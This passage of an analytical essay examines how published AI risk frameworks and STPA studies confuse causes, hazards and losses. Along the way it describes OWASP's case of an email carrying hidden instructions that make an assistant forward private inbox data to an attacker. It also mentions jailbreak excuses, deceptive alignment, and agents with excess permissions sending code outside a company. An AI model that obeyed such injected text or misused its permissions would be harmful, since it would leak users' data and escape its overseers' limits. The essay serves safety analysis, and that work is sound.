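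Feakins and colleagues' example of a safety case for advanced AI is open to a similar objection. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The example lists two "hazardous events" under that goal: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and CBRN capabilities, which concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are properties of the model rather than events or conditions of the whole system. Inverting the second would require a model without the capability, but Feakins and colleagues say developers cannot completely design it out, given the scale of the training data. Their example also covers controls during development, deployment and later monitoring, which make more sense if the hazard is that a user receives dangerous help.

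Listing a loss as a hazard creates a claim that the evidence cannot fully support. Hawkins and colleagues include hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, among the hazards of an insulin pump. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses a similar pump, whose hazard log lists hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar) and infection. All three happen to the patient. Someone who takes the right amount of insulin and then skips lunch may become hypoglycaemic even if the pump works perfectly, so tests of the pump cannot show that hypoglycaemia won't happen.

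The earlier pump example partly fixes this problem at the next level down in its argument. To support the claim about hypoglycaemia, Hawkins and colleagues address the "hazard of excess insulin" in each of the pump's delivery modes. The pump's designers can control excess insulin. The analysis then has one hazard leading to another, but a reader can still follow the argument from the pump to the patient.

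Lists of outcomes do have an advantage, because users tend to report what happened to them. In Hawkins's example, the completeness of the log is challenged because experience with earlier pumps showed that their materials could cause allergic reactions. The developers then add allergic reaction to the log and a matching claim to the safety case. A log that described only states of the pump might have made that gap harder to notice.

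The top claim of a safety case can also properly be about a loss. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Decision-makers want to know this, but no practical test can establish it directly, so the argument has to rely on claims about the system, such as that the agent cannot delete customer records without approval.

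### The case for starting from causes

Many engineers deliberately start from causes. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they divide a system into components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects. The people who know a component best can do this without first agreeing on what the whole system must never do. They may also find a hazard nobody had thought of. In AI security, the MITRE ATLAS Matrix catalogues attack tactics, so a developer can start from an existing list.

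Causes are often much easier to test, too. In the invented example, fabrication occurs once in 200 conversations and an excessive dose once in 12,500. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about five fabrications but would have only about an 8% chance of containing an excessive dose. To be 95% confident that the hazard occurs less than once in 12,500 conversations, testers would need roughly 37,500 random conversations with no excessive dose. *An STPA Primer* acknowledges that, more generally, testing cannot verify a requirement about what a system must not do. Some government agencies forbid such requirements for that reason, and engineers have to use other methods, such as formal analysis, to verify them.

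A cause can also deserve attention even if it rarely leads to harm. Leveson gives the example of drunk driving. Most drunk drivers get home without an accident, and sober drivers have accidents too, but drunk driving still causes accidents and is worth preventing. By the same reasoning, the 0.8% figure does not justify ignoring fabrication. If fabrication contributes to many hazards, reducing it may be the most useful thing a developer can do.

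These are good reasons to keep lists of causes, but not to call the causes hazards. Even in FMEA, analysts look beyond the component to identify the effect of each failure. Leveson and Thomas describe a variant, failure modes and effects criticality analysis, that covers only the failures that can lead to a critical loss, so its users have to separate dangerous failures from harmless ones.

Leveson and Thomas report that in comparative evaluations, STPA found every causal scenario that the traditional methods found, and many more, at a much lower cost. They developed and promote the method, so the claim needs independent support. Even if it is right, it concerns complete hazard analyses and doesn't show that a team with only an afternoon for the work should discard a useful list of jailbreaks.

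Each cause needs a link to a hazard. Car and aircraft standards already require something like this. *System Safety Requirements Decomposition Compliance Argument Pattern* (2014) describes their rules for dividing the safety requirements on a system's hazards among failures of its components. The pattern is a template for arguing that meeting the component requirements also meets the hazard requirements. An analyst can start from either the causes or the hazards, as long as the finished argument connects them.

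Links also make a broad cause such as fabrication easier to assess, because the analyst can add up what it contributes to each hazard without counting the hazards twice. They can also show when a safeguard's failure shares a cause with the danger it is meant to contain. In one of the 2013 aircraft battery incidents that Leveson and Thomas describe, a ventilation system should have cleared the smoke from a malfunctioning battery, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system, so its valves could not move. On a flat list, "battery malfunctions" and "valves do not open" would look like separate problems, but an analyst who traced both back from "smoke builds up in the cabin" would be more likely to see that the first could cause the second.

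If a cause has no link to any hazard, the analyst has to find out why. The cause may be harmless in this system, like an invented publication date in a story. Or the list of causes may have revealed a gap in the hazard list.

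## What published AI risk lists contain

Few of the best-known lists of AI dangers are presented as hazard lists. Most of their authors call the entries risks, and a list of risks can reasonably include causes and losses. Such a list misleads only if its authors promise one type of entry and supply another, or if a reader copies its entries into a column headed "Hazards".

Sorting the entries requires a rule, and the tables below follow this one:

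- The definition decides the type, not the label. If the main parts of a definition are of different types, the entry is mixed.
- The system is a generative AI application, including its model, data, filters, tools, interface and operating staff.
- An entry is a loss if its definition describes harm to people, organisations or the environment. It is a hazard if it describes something the whole system does, or makes possible for a user, that can lead to a loss and that designers should prevent. It is a cause if it describes a fault, an attack, a design flaw or an arrangement that comes earlier in the chain.

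### NIST's twelve risks

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | NIST's definition, in brief | Type |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Hazard |
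| Confabulation | Confidently stated false content that may mislead users | Cause (failure mode) |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of and access to such content, including advice to self-harm | Hazard |
| Data privacy | Impacts of leaking, misusing or de-anonymising personal data | Loss |
| Environmental impacts | Impacts of heavy computing use, which may damage ecosystems | Loss |
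| Harmful bias or homogenization | Amplified social biases, uneven performance between groups, and overly uniform outputs | Mixed: loss and causes |
| Human-AI configuration | Arrangements and interactions that can lead people to over-rely on a system, avoid it needlessly or become attached to it | Cause |
| Information integrity | Lower barriers to producing content that blurs fact and fiction or serves disinformation campaigns | Hazard |
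| Information security | Lower barriers to cyberattacks, and more ways to attack the AI system itself | Mixed: hazard and cause |
| Intellectual property | Easier copying of protected content without permission, and easier exposure of trade secrets | Hazard |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Easier production of and access to abusive imagery, including synthetic images of child abuse | Hazard |
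| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable components from other companies, and poor vetting of suppliers | Cause |

By this rule, the list has five hazards, three causes, two losses and two mixed entries. Data privacy is the hardest entry to classify. A leak can itself be a loss if the stakeholders count it as one, and NIST's definition covers both the leak and its impacts.

NIST calls hallucination "confabulation", and its discussion supports treating confabulation as a cause. The danger arises when users believe the false content and act on it, as when an invented summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. NIST also notes that people who generate images, audio or video may want content that isn't factual.

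"Environmental impacts" names a loss. Its definition describes that loss, damage to ecosystems, and a cause, heavy use of computing. It doesn't include any condition of the system that a designer could limit, such as a model using more energy per answer than its operator has budgeted for.

"Value chain and component integration" concerns how an organisation acquires datasets, models and software libraries. Poor vetting harms nobody until a bad component makes the system do something dangerous, so this entry comes earlier in the causal chain than confabulation. Poor vetting might cause confabulation if the unvetted component is a dataset full of errors.

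NIST acknowledges that it labels each risk by its "outcome, object, or source", so some are risks *to* something and others are risks *of* or *from* something. It defines risk as a measure that combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences, but none of the twelve entries gives either. The entries are therefore topics under which an organisation can look for risks. Such a list is useful, and NIST invites organisations to categorise the entries further in their own way.

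One grouping that NIST suggests divides the risks into technical faults, human misuse and effects on society, and data privacy appears in all three groups. A developer may train a model on personal data without consent, an attacker may extract data that the model has memorised, and a model may correctly infer sensitive information it was never given. These problems need different safeguards, but a register with one row for "data privacy" would have one owner for all of them.

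The hazards in the table have a different weakness. Six of the twelve definitions describe something becoming easier, with phrases such as "eased access" or "lowered barriers", which only makes sense relative to a baseline. NIST says similarly, in a footnote about bias, that the notion of harm presumes a baseline that the harmful factor makes worse. In the 2024 guide, NIST cited research in which models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond an ordinary web search. On a literal reading, a model that provided a dangerous but easily found recipe would not have eased access to anything. A developer who wants to turn the entry into a constraint has to choose the baseline first and revisit it as models improve.

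Jailbreaking does not have its own entry. NIST describes it under dangerous content as manipulating prompts to get round output controls, and adds that it is also relevant to weapons information, privacy, security and abusive imagery. This placement is sensible because jailbreaking is a cause that can lead to several hazards. NIST also leaves the bioweapon attack itself off the list and includes only the help a system might give towards one. Of the labels "jailbreak", "hallucination" and "bioweapon attack", only "hallucination" has its own entry, so it is the one a reader is most likely to copy into a hazard register by mistake.

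### OWASP's ten security risks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers compile ranked lists of software security problems. In August 2026, it released the current edition of its Top 10 for applications built on large language models (OWASP, 2026). The table follows the order given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The type listed for each entry is based on the description of the new edition in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* or, if the magazine does not describe the entry, on OWASP's 2025 wording.

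| Entry | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Cause | An input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Hazard | The system exposes confidential data through an unauthorised channel |
| 3. Excessive agency | Cause | The designers gave the model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4. Supply chain | Cause | Weaknesses in bought-in data, models or platforms |
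| 5. Data and model poisoning | Cause | Someone manipulates the data that shapes the model |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Hazard | The application allows uncontrolled use, which can stop the service or run up huge costs |
| 7. Misinformation | Usually a hazard | Credible false information may influence a decision or an automated action |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Depends on the content | A hazard if the hidden text is confidential, a cause if it only helps an attacker |
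| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Cause | Faults in the component that finds documents for the model |
| 10. Improper output handling | Cause | Too little checking of the model's output before other software uses it |

Six of the ten entries on OWASP's list are causes, as one would expect from people whose job is to find and fix weaknesses. OWASP calls the entries "security risks" in its 2026 material and called several of them vulnerabilities in the 2025 edition. Neither term implies that the entries are hazards. The list would mislead only if someone retitled it as a list of hazards, because most of the entries would then be mislabeled.

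"Vulnerability" doesn't fit every entry either, because a vulnerability is a weakness and misinformation is something the system produces. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* calls misinformation a "core vulnerability" and lists hallucination among its major causes, along with others such as biased training data. OWASP's misinformation therefore comes one step after NIST's confabulation. If a filter stops a false answer, the confabulation has still happened, but the misinformation has not reached anyone.

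Individual OWASP entries separate causes, failure modes and losses far better than the ranking does. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines its subject as the vulnerability that lets bad model output cause damaging actions, whatever made the output bad. It separately lists triggers (hallucination and prompt injection), root causes (too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy) and impacts. The impacts depend on which other systems the application can reach.

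OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email using a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. In STPA terms, the malicious email and the unnecessary sending function are both causes. The hazard is that the assistant sends private information to someone who has no right to it.

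OWASP suggests using a plug-in that can only read mail, logging in with read-only permission, or making the user press "send" on every draft. None of these fixes requires the model to recognise the attack. OWASP separately lists measures that only limit the damage, such as monitoring and a cap on how many messages the assistant can send. This roughly matches Leveson and Thomas's division between constraints that prevent a hazard and constraints that apply once prevention has failed.

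Mislabeling a cause as a hazard and listing it first can narrow the search for repairs, but it doesn't have to. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. A team could follow that advice without writing a hazard list.

The mixture is a bigger problem for the ranking, because one incident can fall under several entries, which makes incidents hard to count by entry. The email attack involves the top three: prompt injection, information disclosure and excessive agency. OWASP drew on thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition, and the magazine reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked by incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injection,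 so fewer clean cases reach public databases.

The types of the entries may also be part of the explanation. People who report an incident can usually see that data leaked or that an answer was false, but they may never learn that an injected prompt caused it. Misinformation, which is visible in the output, ranks among the top threats by number of incidents. Practitioners' opinions and the incident record also agree closely on information disclosure. A cause can have a low count even when the hazard it leads to has a high one, which a single ranking cannot show.

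### AILuminate: crimes on the label, responses in the definition

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0 of a safety benchmark developed by a working group at the non-profit MLCommons. The benchmark tests how general-purpose chatbots respond to prompts meant to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. The prompts cover twelve categories, and the benchmark does use the word "hazard" for them.

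Each definition describes a response that the chatbot must not give, but several of the category names look like textbook errors. "Violent crimes" and "suicide and self-harm" refer to events that happen to people outside the system, and a chatbot's designers cannot prevent crime in general.

| Label | What the label alone suggests | Unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | A loss, or an event outside the system | Enables, encourages or endorses violent crime |
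| Defamation | A loss | Is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation |
| Privacy | Something people value | Contains sensitive, non-public personal information that could undermine someone's security |
| Specialized advice | A normal function of the product | Gives medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without a disclaimer |
| Sexual content | A normal function of some products | Contains pornography or engages the user in erotic chat |

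The test of enabling, encouraging or endorsing also covers sex-related crimes, nonviolent crimes, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. The rule is stricter for child sexual exploitation, where even a response that only describes the abuse is unacceptable. Hate and intellectual property are defined differently, but also by what the response contains.

All twelve entries therefore have the same type, and they come close to STPA hazards if the system boundary is around the chatbot. The rule for violent crimes, for example, inverts easily into the constraint that the chatbot must not enable, encourage or endorse violent crime, and testers can look for breaches. The list is tighter than its cited definition requires. Ghosh and colleagues say they follow the OECD and describe hazards as "potential sources of harm", which is closer to ISO's wording than to the OECD's.

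The benchmark also separates causes from hazards. Within each category, the prompts vary but the hazard stays the same. Some prompts imitate naive users who ask outright for something dangerous. Others imitate users who know a little about AI safety and offer an excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. This excuse is a simple jailbreak, and the benchmark treats it as a possible cause of the hazard. Annotators judge the response, not the prompt, and a response can break the rules of a different category from the one its prompt was written to test.

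The standard deals with context much as STPA does. Under its guidance to annotators, characters in a story may say things that the chatbot may not say directly to a user. For example, one bank robber may encourage another. A company that applies the standard can also exclude the "contextual" categories (sexual content and specialised advice) if they are not a problem in its product, just as an STPA analyst leaves out anything the designers don't want to prevent.

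The category for specialised advice shows that an entry can have the right type and still miss the danger. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to check only whether the response contains advice and whether it contains a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true. Under that instruction, a response that recommends far too much painkiller passes if it adds "please consult a doctor", while one that states the correct maximum without a disclaimer fails. The category therefore mostly detects a missing safeguard. This choice is understandable because accuracy in medicine, law and finance is hard to judge at scale, but a company that runs a health assistant would need its own hazard for excessive doses.

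Ghosh and colleagues state that the taxonomy was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm. The test's design is consistent with this. The official set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, however common such requests are in real life. Each test consists of one prompt and one response, so it cannot detect a danger that builds up over a long conversation. Neither type of imitation user is an expert attacker who keeps refining a prompt. A grade shows how often a chatbot gives unacceptable responses under these conditions, but a risk estimate would also need to account for who asks and what they do with the answer.

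The labels can still mislead anyone who reads only the summary. If a company copies the twelve names into its risk register without the definitions, "violent crimes" again names a loss instead of a hazard, and the person responsible for that row has nothing to test. Longer names such as "response enables violent crime" would identify the hazard even without the definitions.

### Sorting 1,700 risks at once

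The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from other people's lists, so it includes whatever types of entry those lists contain. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that the repository now covers more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. Slattery and colleagues, who built the repository, found that causes and "mid-level hazards or harms" would not fit into one scheme, so they made two taxonomies.

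The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether it is caused intentionally, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy groups risks into seven areas of impact, such as discrimination, each divided into subdomains. A reader can therefore search for unintentional risks that arise before deployment, or for all privacy risks.

Having two taxonomies is an improvement on a single list. Both describe properties of an entry, but neither requires anyone to decide whether the entry is a cause, a hazard or a loss. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the repository lists "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of diversity in development teams" as entries of equal rank. All three could go in the discrimination domain. Their causal codes might differ, since a human assembles a team and an AI produces an outcome, but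 the codes would not show that the team might have contributed to the outcome.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the conflation of types in risk taxonomies in general "pervasive" and its effect on test design "debilitating", though they do not call it a flaw in a collection meant to preserve its sources. An evaluator has to know what to measure, how to detect it and what to recommend, and a flat list doesn't show which entries answer which question.

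Their own scheme has three categories. A risk is an abstract harm, such as worse outcomes for members of a protected group. A mechanism is a concrete way that risk shows up, such as a service that works less well for some groups or a design that excludes people with disabilities. The third category is "causes or interventions", and unrepresentative training data is an example of a cause. This category is odd because it groups things that help produce a harm with things meant to reduce it.

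The paper demonstrates the scheme on leaks of personal data and tests two mechanisms separately. In disclosure, someone enters personal data into a conversation and the model later reveals it to another party. In memorization, the model reproduces personal data from its training. For disclosure, the paper uses published benchmark results from an early version of GPT-4, which revealed email addresses in 0% of trials with no prior example, 51% after one example of such a leak, and 84% after three.

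A single average would have hidden that pattern. The benchmark grades a model on its worst result, which earns this one an E, the lowest mark. It also grades memorization more strictly than disclosure. A leak rate of 30% puts a model in the most severe band for memorization, compared with 60% for disclosure, because people whose data was in the training set have no idea that it might come out. One hazard, "the system reveals personal data to someone with no right to it", can therefore occur by several routes, each with its own test. This is a good reason to keep the types separate, although the figures come from a benchmark of a model and not from an audit of a complete application.

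The evidence that conflation is pervasive is weaker. The paper gives no count, only three examples that it later attributes to the MIT repository: biased data, discriminatory outcomes and teams that lack diversity. The table of NIST's entries and the OWASP ranking give the claim some independent support, but two lists do not establish how common the problem is among 74.

The paper also uses its categories inconsistently. It calls "unrepresentative training data" a cause and, in the next sentence, calls "dataset bias" a mechanism, though the two phrases can mean nearly the same thing. Its fully worked example suggests that biased data is a cause, because the four mechanisms of discrimination it lists are all things an auditor could observe in how the system treats people, and the data comes before that treatment.

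The top level of the taxonomy is mixed as well. Its governance category covers inadequate accountability, documentation and compliance processes. The authors justify including it by arguing that systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check for fairness before deployment. By that argument, poor governance is a cause of discrimination, yet discrimination has its own category. The security and misuse category also includes causes, such as data poisoning attacks. An auditor may have good practical reasons to give governance its own chapter, since checking documents is different work from testing a model, but this groups entries by the type of audit they need rather than by whether they are causes, failure modes, hazards or losses.

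All three authors work for Eticas, which sells AI audits, and they disclose this interest. They argue that existing taxonomies stop short of usable tests, a gap their product fills. They publish the mechanisms for only a few worked examples and keep the rest as part of the company's paid method. Only 32 of the taxonomy's 70 active entries are public, so outsiders cannot check whether the separation of risks from mechanisms holds throughout.

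### Looser talk of risks and harms

The vocabulary slips in individual papers and reports, too. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, an opinion piece for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, collect four cases:

- A Microsoft taxonomy classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm.
- A 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell lists security breaches as a type of harm, next to monetary loss and damage to reputation.
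- A Google DeepMind paper on language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably.
- The International AI Safety Report describes a taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards.

Microsoft makes the clearest error by listing a missing fail-safe as a hazard. A missing fail-safe is a cause under any of the definitions, because it is the absence of a safeguard and injures nobody until something else goes wrong.

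The security breach is a less clear case. Pownall and Kanayama say that a breach is not harmful in itself but can lead to harm. That describes many breaches, but a hospital may regard the exposure of its patients' records as a loss even if no one exploits them. STPA lets stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, so Critch and Russell's entry could be correct.

In the fourth case, the report misdescribed the taxonomy of AIAAIC, a group founded by Pownall, one of the report's own writers. A taxonomy of harms records kinds of damage, but a reader who expects hazards would look in it for things that designers can prevent.

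Pownall and Kanayama's own definitions would also fail a strict check. They define risks as negative impacts that will occur and harms as those that have already occurred. But a risk may never lead to harm, which is why NIST includes probability in its definition. They distinguish the two mainly by timing, but timing alone cannot separate a cause from a hazard because both come before the harm.

They suggest that companies prefer to talk about risk because it makes present damage sound speculative and so deflects responsibility. They offer no evidence about motives, but the effect they describe is possible. If a system has already leaked customers' records, an entry headed "data privacy risk" does not show that the loss has happened. A separate column for losses would make this clear.

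### Causes and capabilities as hazards by design

Some frameworks deliberately classify causes as hazards. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer et al., 2023) uses "AI hazard" to mean a root cause of AI risk. It recommends that developers identify and treat each root cause as early as possible while building a system. This makes sense because a team can examine its training data months before it has a working application to test.

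The PRA for AI project adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a way of estimating how likely different chains of events are to end in harm. The project's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* has four top-level categories of "aspects". Capabilities are what the AI can do, such as reasoning or acting autonomously. Domain knowledge is expertise that could enable harm, for example in biology. Affordances are the ways the system can interact with its surroundings, including through tools it can access. Impact domains are where harm finally occurs, in individuals, society or the biosphere.

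Each category divides into groups, then particular aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally single hazards. The project describes a single hazard as a potential harm or a vulnerability, so the word covers both ends of the causal chain. It uses both because people who write lists from memory overlook things. An assessor who works forwards from what a system can do, and backwards from what could be damaged, has two chances to find each danger.

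The method works only if nobody mistakes an aspect for a hazard. "Multilinguality" is one of the listed capabilities, and inverting it gives the constraint that the system must not operate in several languages, which no customer would accept. But it can help an assessor find hazards, for example by prompting them to check whether the filters work equally well in every language the model supports. If they don't, a well-formed hazard is that the system gives weapon-making instructions to users who ask in a language its filters do not cover. The resulting loss is bodily harm, which the taxonomy includes among its impact domains.

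The project's reasons support recording capabilities and impacts and linking them, but they don't require one word for both. Root causes can also be recorded without being called hazards, since ISO's general risk vocabulary has the broader term "risk source". Schnitzer and colleagues could have used that term without changing their process.

A list can use its own definition of "hazard" without causing confusion, as long as the definition stays with the list. Confusion arises when a company merges lists from several frameworks that all have "hazard" in the heading. Poor training data from a list of root causes, multilinguality from a list of capabilities and violent crimes from AILuminate would then share a column, although each entry was defensible in its original list. Before merging the lists, someone has to check their definitions and reclassify every entry.

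## Hazard lists that safety analysts have written for AI systems

Analysts who use STPA commit to separating hazards from causes and losses, which most compilers of AI risk lists do not, so it is fair to judge their work by the method's criteria. Under those criteria, a hazard is a preventable state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. Published STPA studies of AI list losses and hazards separately, but many of the listed hazards are causes, weak safeguards or reworded losses.

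### Sepsis alerts, insulin doses and storyboards

In an early application, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, used STPA on three AI systems:

- A statistical model under development in the Netherlands warns clinicians that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone suspects it. A clinician makes the final decision.
- An algorithm under development in Canada learns each diabetic patient's needs and sets the insulin dose for an artificial pancreas. No human approves the doses.
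- Image generators turn text into pictures, which artists use to plan videos.

Only two of the fourteen losses named across the three systems are death or injury. The others include patient privacy, a physician's reputation, a diabetic patient's comfort and autonomy, and an artist's creativity. STPA allows this range because the stakeholders choose what counts as a loss. Rismani and colleagues recommend published taxonomies of AI harm as one source of losses. Such taxonomies are useful for this purpose, although they make poor hazard registers.

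For each system, the analysts drew three boundaries around activities such as preparing the data, building the model and using the product. One hazard they listed for the team building the sepsis model is producing a model that "does not meet performance requirements". The team can prevent this, so the entry suits its boundary, although a hospital using the finished model would call the same shortfall a cause. But the wording is too general because it covers different hazards with different losses. A model can miss infected babies, who may die as a result, or raise false alarms, which mainly waste time.

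"Clinician misdiagnoses the patient" is a better entry. It fits a system boundary that includes the clinician, it can lead to death if the baby is infected, and it doesn't specify whether the software or the clinician went wrong. A third hazard, for the storyboard tool, is that the video spreads "false and harmful information". This entry uses the word "harmful" where it should define the harm. Rismani and colleagues link the hazard only to lost quality and lost reputation, because none of their losses for the storyboard tool covers viewers who believe the false information. Checking which losses a hazard is linked to can therefore reveal a missing loss.

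Rismani and colleagues argue that STPA finds problems that reviewers would miss if they examined the dataset, the model and the interface separately. For example, model developers often use a dataset that another group collected earlier, and have no established way to report the dataset's faults to that group. In the storyboard case, the analyst who sets safety requirements for the data may have no time to review it before the launch. In the sepsis case, the data team might give the model a clinical variable that already reflects a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, so the model could do well in tests but be useless as an early warning.

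These findings are causes that came from the later steps of the analysis, after the hazard list was finished. They are plausible, but nobody did an ordinary component-by-component review of the same three systems, so there is no way to count how many of these causes such a review would have missed.

The study shows that the method is feasible, since the same steps worked, with small adaptations, for a simple statistical model, a learning algorithm and an image generator. It can't show that the resulting lists prevent losses, because Rismani and colleagues did not follow the systems into use. Showing that would require comparing the harm done by similar systems with and without such an analysis.

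### Separate columns with the wrong contents

AI writers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) separates them. A hazard is a condition that can result in a system producing harm, and its risk is its likelihood and severity. "Threat" is a security term for an undesirable event that can affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Threats can lead to hazards, and Khlaaf also allows analysts to treat a threat as a type of hazard. A jailbreak would fit her definition of a threat fairly well.

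Her example of a hazard is a language model that generates text encoding bias "in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups". She rates its severity as critical and its likelihood as occasional (between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10). This hazard is an output, so it fits a system boundary drawn around the model or the service that sells access to it. But the wording includes the harm, so a tester would have to find out what happened to the people affected. "The model suggests lower salaries for women than for men with the same CV" would be easier to test, because the tester would need only the outputs.

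Khlaaf also provides a sample worksheet with separate columns for the source of a hazard, the hazard, the event that triggers it and its potential effects. The table shows simplified versions of her three examples.

| Hazard column | Effects column | Type of the first entry under STPA |
|---|---|---|
| A training dataset for a skin-cancer classifier represents some groups poorly | The classifier is more likely to miss skin cancer | Cause. The missed cancer is the hazard. |
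| An invalid number reaches the speed-limit setting of a self-driving car | The car accelerates out of control, which may injure or kill someone | Cause. The acceleration is the hazard and the injury is the loss. |
| People who label data see material promoting hate crimes against their gender identity | Mental distress, possibly with long-term illness | Hazard, if the labelling work is inside the boundary. The distress is the loss. |

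Khlaaf builds on the US military standard, whose looser definition of a hazard arguably covers all three entries, and she deliberately chose examples from different levels of a system. But the effects column lists a hazard in the first row, a hazard and a loss in the second, and only losses in the third, so comparing the rows by severity would mean comparing different stages of the causal chain.

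The loss and hazard columns can also repeat each other. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) adapts STPA to AI ethics, and its case study is software that shortlists job applicants. For the principle of transparency, it lists eight losses and eleven hazards. The first loss is the loss of documentation about the data, and the first hazard is that nobody obtained the required documentation. Both entries describe the same missing documentation, so no environmental condition is needed for the hazard to lead to the loss.

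They also link a hazard to a loss it can't cause. The hazard is that an explanation scores low on faithfulness, meaning that it poorly reflects how the model reached its decision, and the loss is the loss of any evaluation of faithfulness. An explanation can't score low unless someone has evaluated it.

A more useful list for hiring software would probably start with harm to applicants, although stakeholders may count missing documentation as a loss in itself. The loss would be that a qualified person unfairly misses out on a job. The hazard would be that the software rejects applicants on grounds unrelated to the job, and missing documentation would be one reason nobody noticed.

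*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains a different mistake. Its example is an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chats for bomb threats. The table words the hazards as constraints "not met", such as a constraint on flagging conversations appropriately, instead of inverting hazards into constraints. This is circular, because a reader must already know the hazard to know what "appropriately" requires.

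One entry describes a constraint that the agent meets "in a way that increases risk". If meeting a constraint makes the system more dangerous, the analyst has written the wrong constraint. The accompanying discussion has a much better description of the hazard, which is that bombing threats go unflagged. That is a condition of the whole monitoring system, and whether it leads to deaths depends on the bomber, who is part of the environment.

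### When the hazard is a weak safeguard

The most detailed recent list comes from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They analyse an imaginary but typical AI developer whose own staff use an AI agent to write code, and they draw the system boundary around the whole company. Their eight hazards include these three:

- "AI system possesses technical permissions that exceed the requirements of its assigned task"
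- "AI-generated outputs are integrated without effective independent verification"
- "Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model"

All three describe conditions that the company can prevent. They are less clearly hazards of the whole system, because the second and third describe a safeguard that is missing or too weak, as do six of the eight hazards overall. A missing safeguard is normally a cause, like the inadequate fail-safes in Microsoft's taxonomy.

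Excess permissions are the hardest of the three to classify. They are a state, and staff can check for them at any time. But the definition of a hazard assumes the worst about the environment, and the agent is inside the system boundary, not part of the environment. Even in the worst environment, excess permissions do no damage until someone or something inside the company uses them. If an outsider planted instructions that made the agent send the company's source code to a competitor, the state closest to the loss would be "the agent sends proprietary code outside the company", and the excess permissions would be one of its causes. OWASP's email assistant also had excess permissions, because it could send messages but only needed to read them.

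Carlucci and colleagues' hazard list is missing an entry for unauthorised changes by the agent, even though one of their constraints for excess permissions concerns such changes. They invert each hazard into three constraints, one more than the Handbook's two. For excess permissions, the company must limit the agent to what its task requires, detect and revoke any excess, and, if losses have already occurred, undo whatever the agent did with the extra permissions.

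The links between hazards and losses suggest the same problem. The full list has eight hazards and six losses, and it includes 37 of the 48 possible links between them. It links every hazard to loss of reputation, for example. A hazard can lead to several kinds of loss, as when two aircraft fly too close together, but when a list links most hazards to most losses, the links do little to show an engineer what each hazard would do.

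Companies still have a good practical reason to track these conditions. An unauthorised change may be hard to spot among thousands of legitimate ones, while a company can read the agent's permissions from its settings and correct them before anything happens. Permissions are therefore worth checking often, even if the list classes these conditions as causes rather than hazards.

A list of weak safeguards could also miss dangers caused by overly strict ones. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to machine-learning products, gives the example of output validation that suppresses correct answers. If a health assistant's filter blocked a correct warning to call an ambulance, no safeguard would be missing. The hazard "the assistant withholds an urgent warning" would cover that case, whether the filter or the model was responsible.

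Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and say they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occurs in practice. They do not rank the hazards, because the data needed to estimate likelihood and severity isn't public. The list is therefore a set of conditions for a real developer to check, not evidence of how dangerous any developer's arrangements are.

### Loss of control as a hazard and a loss

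Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. By that definition, loss of control is a hazard because it comes before the harm. Yet their list of losses includes "loss of human agency or control over internal infrastructure or codebase" as its sixth entry.

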